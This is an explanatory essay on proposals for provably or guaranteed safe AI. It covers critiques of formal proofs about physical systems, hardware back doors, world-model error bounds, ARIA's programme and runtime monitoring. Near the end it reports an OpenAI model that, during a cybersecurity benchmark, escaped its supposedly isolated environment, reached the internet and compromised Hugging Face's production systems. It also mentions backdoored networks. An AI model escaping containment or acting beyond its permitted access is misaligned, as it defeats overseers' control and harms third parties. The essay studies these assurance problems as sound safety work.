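In a detailed 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson pointed out that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a proof of the kind these proposals describe, although such proofs would be worth a great deal of money. The closest examples cover much less. Engineers used formal tools to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

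His main example is DNA synthesis. To prove that an arbitrary sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also require data on the state of the body at the start, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that meeting the requirement for safety proofs would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

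The literature contains both the strong proposal that Dickson attacks and the weaker one that defenders say is on offer. Dalrymple and colleagues list a modest version, a machine that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". It could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which needs no simulation but would let a new pathogen through. They also propose an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, based on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and require designs to be "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objection does not apply to the list of sequences, but it is a strong objection to the other two proposals.

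*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Omohundro replied to Dickson that the known laws already describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification can require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. Together these replies answer Goertzel well, but they answer Dickson less fully because his objection also concerns computation and data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Engineers usually fill such gaps with measurements, which then become premises of the proof.

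Similar problems arise outside biology. A program might send another company's database a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug. A proof that the program never does this would need an exact description of every system it might reach, including the bugs. Engineers can sometimes prove how their own program behaves, but proving that it harms nothing else is a much larger task.

In his replies, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against a specified class of attackers. He does not claim to prove that an AI system will behave well. Most of the objections about human bodies do not apply to this narrower aim. However, a hostile AI system could still act outside the protected infrastructure, a problem Omohundro called potentially huge.

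### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the synthesiser on the bench matches the one described in the proof. Its circuits might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on. He concludes that any such proof would need to be accompanied by thorough and continuous physical inspection.

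Tegmark and Omohundro cite an example of this threat, an attack that hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. Repeated use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. Their defences include protected manufacturing, several sensors that check one another, and chips that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. But they list provable tamper detection as an open research problem, along with bounding the error when engineers describe a physical device as a computation. They also expect that an attacker who spends enough energy can destroy any device.

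The problem was still open in 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan published that May, Ammann notes that anyone who relies on another party's proof needs good reason to think it is about the system in question. Both sides therefore recognise the difficulty but disagree about how soon engineers can overcome it.

### Justifying the world model

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and thinks it belongs in a mix of methods. But he objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time this would take listing possible threats and asking directly why each would or would not cause harm.

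Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. One is to include the world model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a plan of 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives 37%. The formula is sound, but the proof does not provide ε. Someone has to estimate it from evidence, and very small values are as hard to establish by testing as very low failure rates.

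They also argue that an AI system must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, good world models are too. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a world model used for a safety proof has to cover every plan that could cause harm.

Their best answer is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down. A list of threats has the same weakness, since it may omit the one that matters. Whether a team finds more of its mistakes by building a world model or by listing threats is a practical question, and neither source compares the two.

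Accurate prediction does not ensure that an AI system acts safely. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works on world models that AI systems learn and use for planning. Errors in a system's observations, memory, planning or control can still make it act unsafely, and these errors can persist when the system updates itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine their predictions while building a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error introduced by the simplification. The combined system is still a research goal.

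### ARIA's programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a programme based on these ideas since 2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives two reasons why the programme changed course.

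AI capabilities advanced faster than the programme had expected. ARIA had reserved £18 million for a team to develop the machine-learning side, but it stopped selecting one because many of the necessary capabilities seemed likely to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). It redirected the money to tools that would let many AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

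The plan still includes power grids and other physical systems, and neither reason implies that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But cybersecurity is one of the areas where a description can match the real system most closely, so the new starting point fits Dickson's view of where proofs work best. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which is much the same point that Hatfield-Dodds made as a criticism.

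### Revising assumptions after deployment

People who value proofs but accept the objections to them propose to keep checking the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong while the system runs. If a monitor finds such a sign, a simpler and more trustworthy backup takes over, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Operators could also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing approval. A shorter period leaves less to prove.

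Krentsel and colleagues describe a fuller procedure for software written by AI agents. When evidence weakens confidence in a program, the people responsible for it should:

1. preserve what they need to reproduce the behaviour;
2. work out whether the code, the requirements, the environment model, the evaluator or a safeguard was at fault;
3. revise whatever was at fault;
4. build and verify the program again;
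5. release it gradually, with clear conditions for stopping.

For the key-value store that kept only seeds, they would repair the specification and the tests, and add a monitor that compares what clients read with what they wrote. Adding reviewers who all worked from the same documents would not be a substitute, because they could all miss what the documents omit.

Every important assumption that people can observe should have its own monitor, so that an alarm can go off before harm occurs. In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of an environment its evaluators had assumed was isolated, reached the internet and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

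Learning from deployment works best when people can notice a failure and recover from it. A wrong payment can lead to a better rule, but a pathogen that gets past a DNA screen may do irreversible damage before anyone revises the screen. Gradual release helps less when a single failure is catastrophic, which is the strongest reason to seek high assurance before deployment, even if it falls short of certainty.

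Under the AMLAS guidance on safety cases for machine learning, a team that verifies a formal model of a learnt component must show before deployment that the formal model represents that component. A proof in exact arithmetic would fail this check for the backdoored networks that Szász and colleagues built.

### Questions of fact and the word "guarantee"

Evidence could settle several of these disagreements, or at least narrow them.

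| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Can AI make verified software cheap? | The cost and size of verified programs that people actually maintain |
| Can code extracted from a neural network match its performance? | Direct comparisons on the same tasks |
| Are world models accurate enough to support useful limits on risk? | Predictions fixed in advance and compared with outcomes, including under attack |
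| Can hardware reliably reveal tampering? | Attacks by independent teams on finished devices |

The answers may differ from one field to another. Success with power grids, for instance, would say little about viruses.

Other disagreements concern what "guarantee" means. Fetzer meant certainty about a physical machine, which no experiment could provide. Dalrymple and colleagues include limits on probabilities and, in some cases, estimates of those limits. Dickson insists that an estimate is not a guarantee. Suppose engineers are 95% confident in their world model and show that, if it is right, a synthesiser makes a dangerous sequence at most once in a million orders. Dalrymple and colleagues could call this a quantitative guarantee and Dickson an estimate, even if they agreed on every number.

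Many people who rely on a claim that an AI system is "guaranteed safe" will take it to mean that no harm can occur. Tegmark and Omohundro encourage that reading when they write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". Their statement is true of the system described in the proof, but it is true of a physical machine only if the description is accurate in every respect that the proof relies on.
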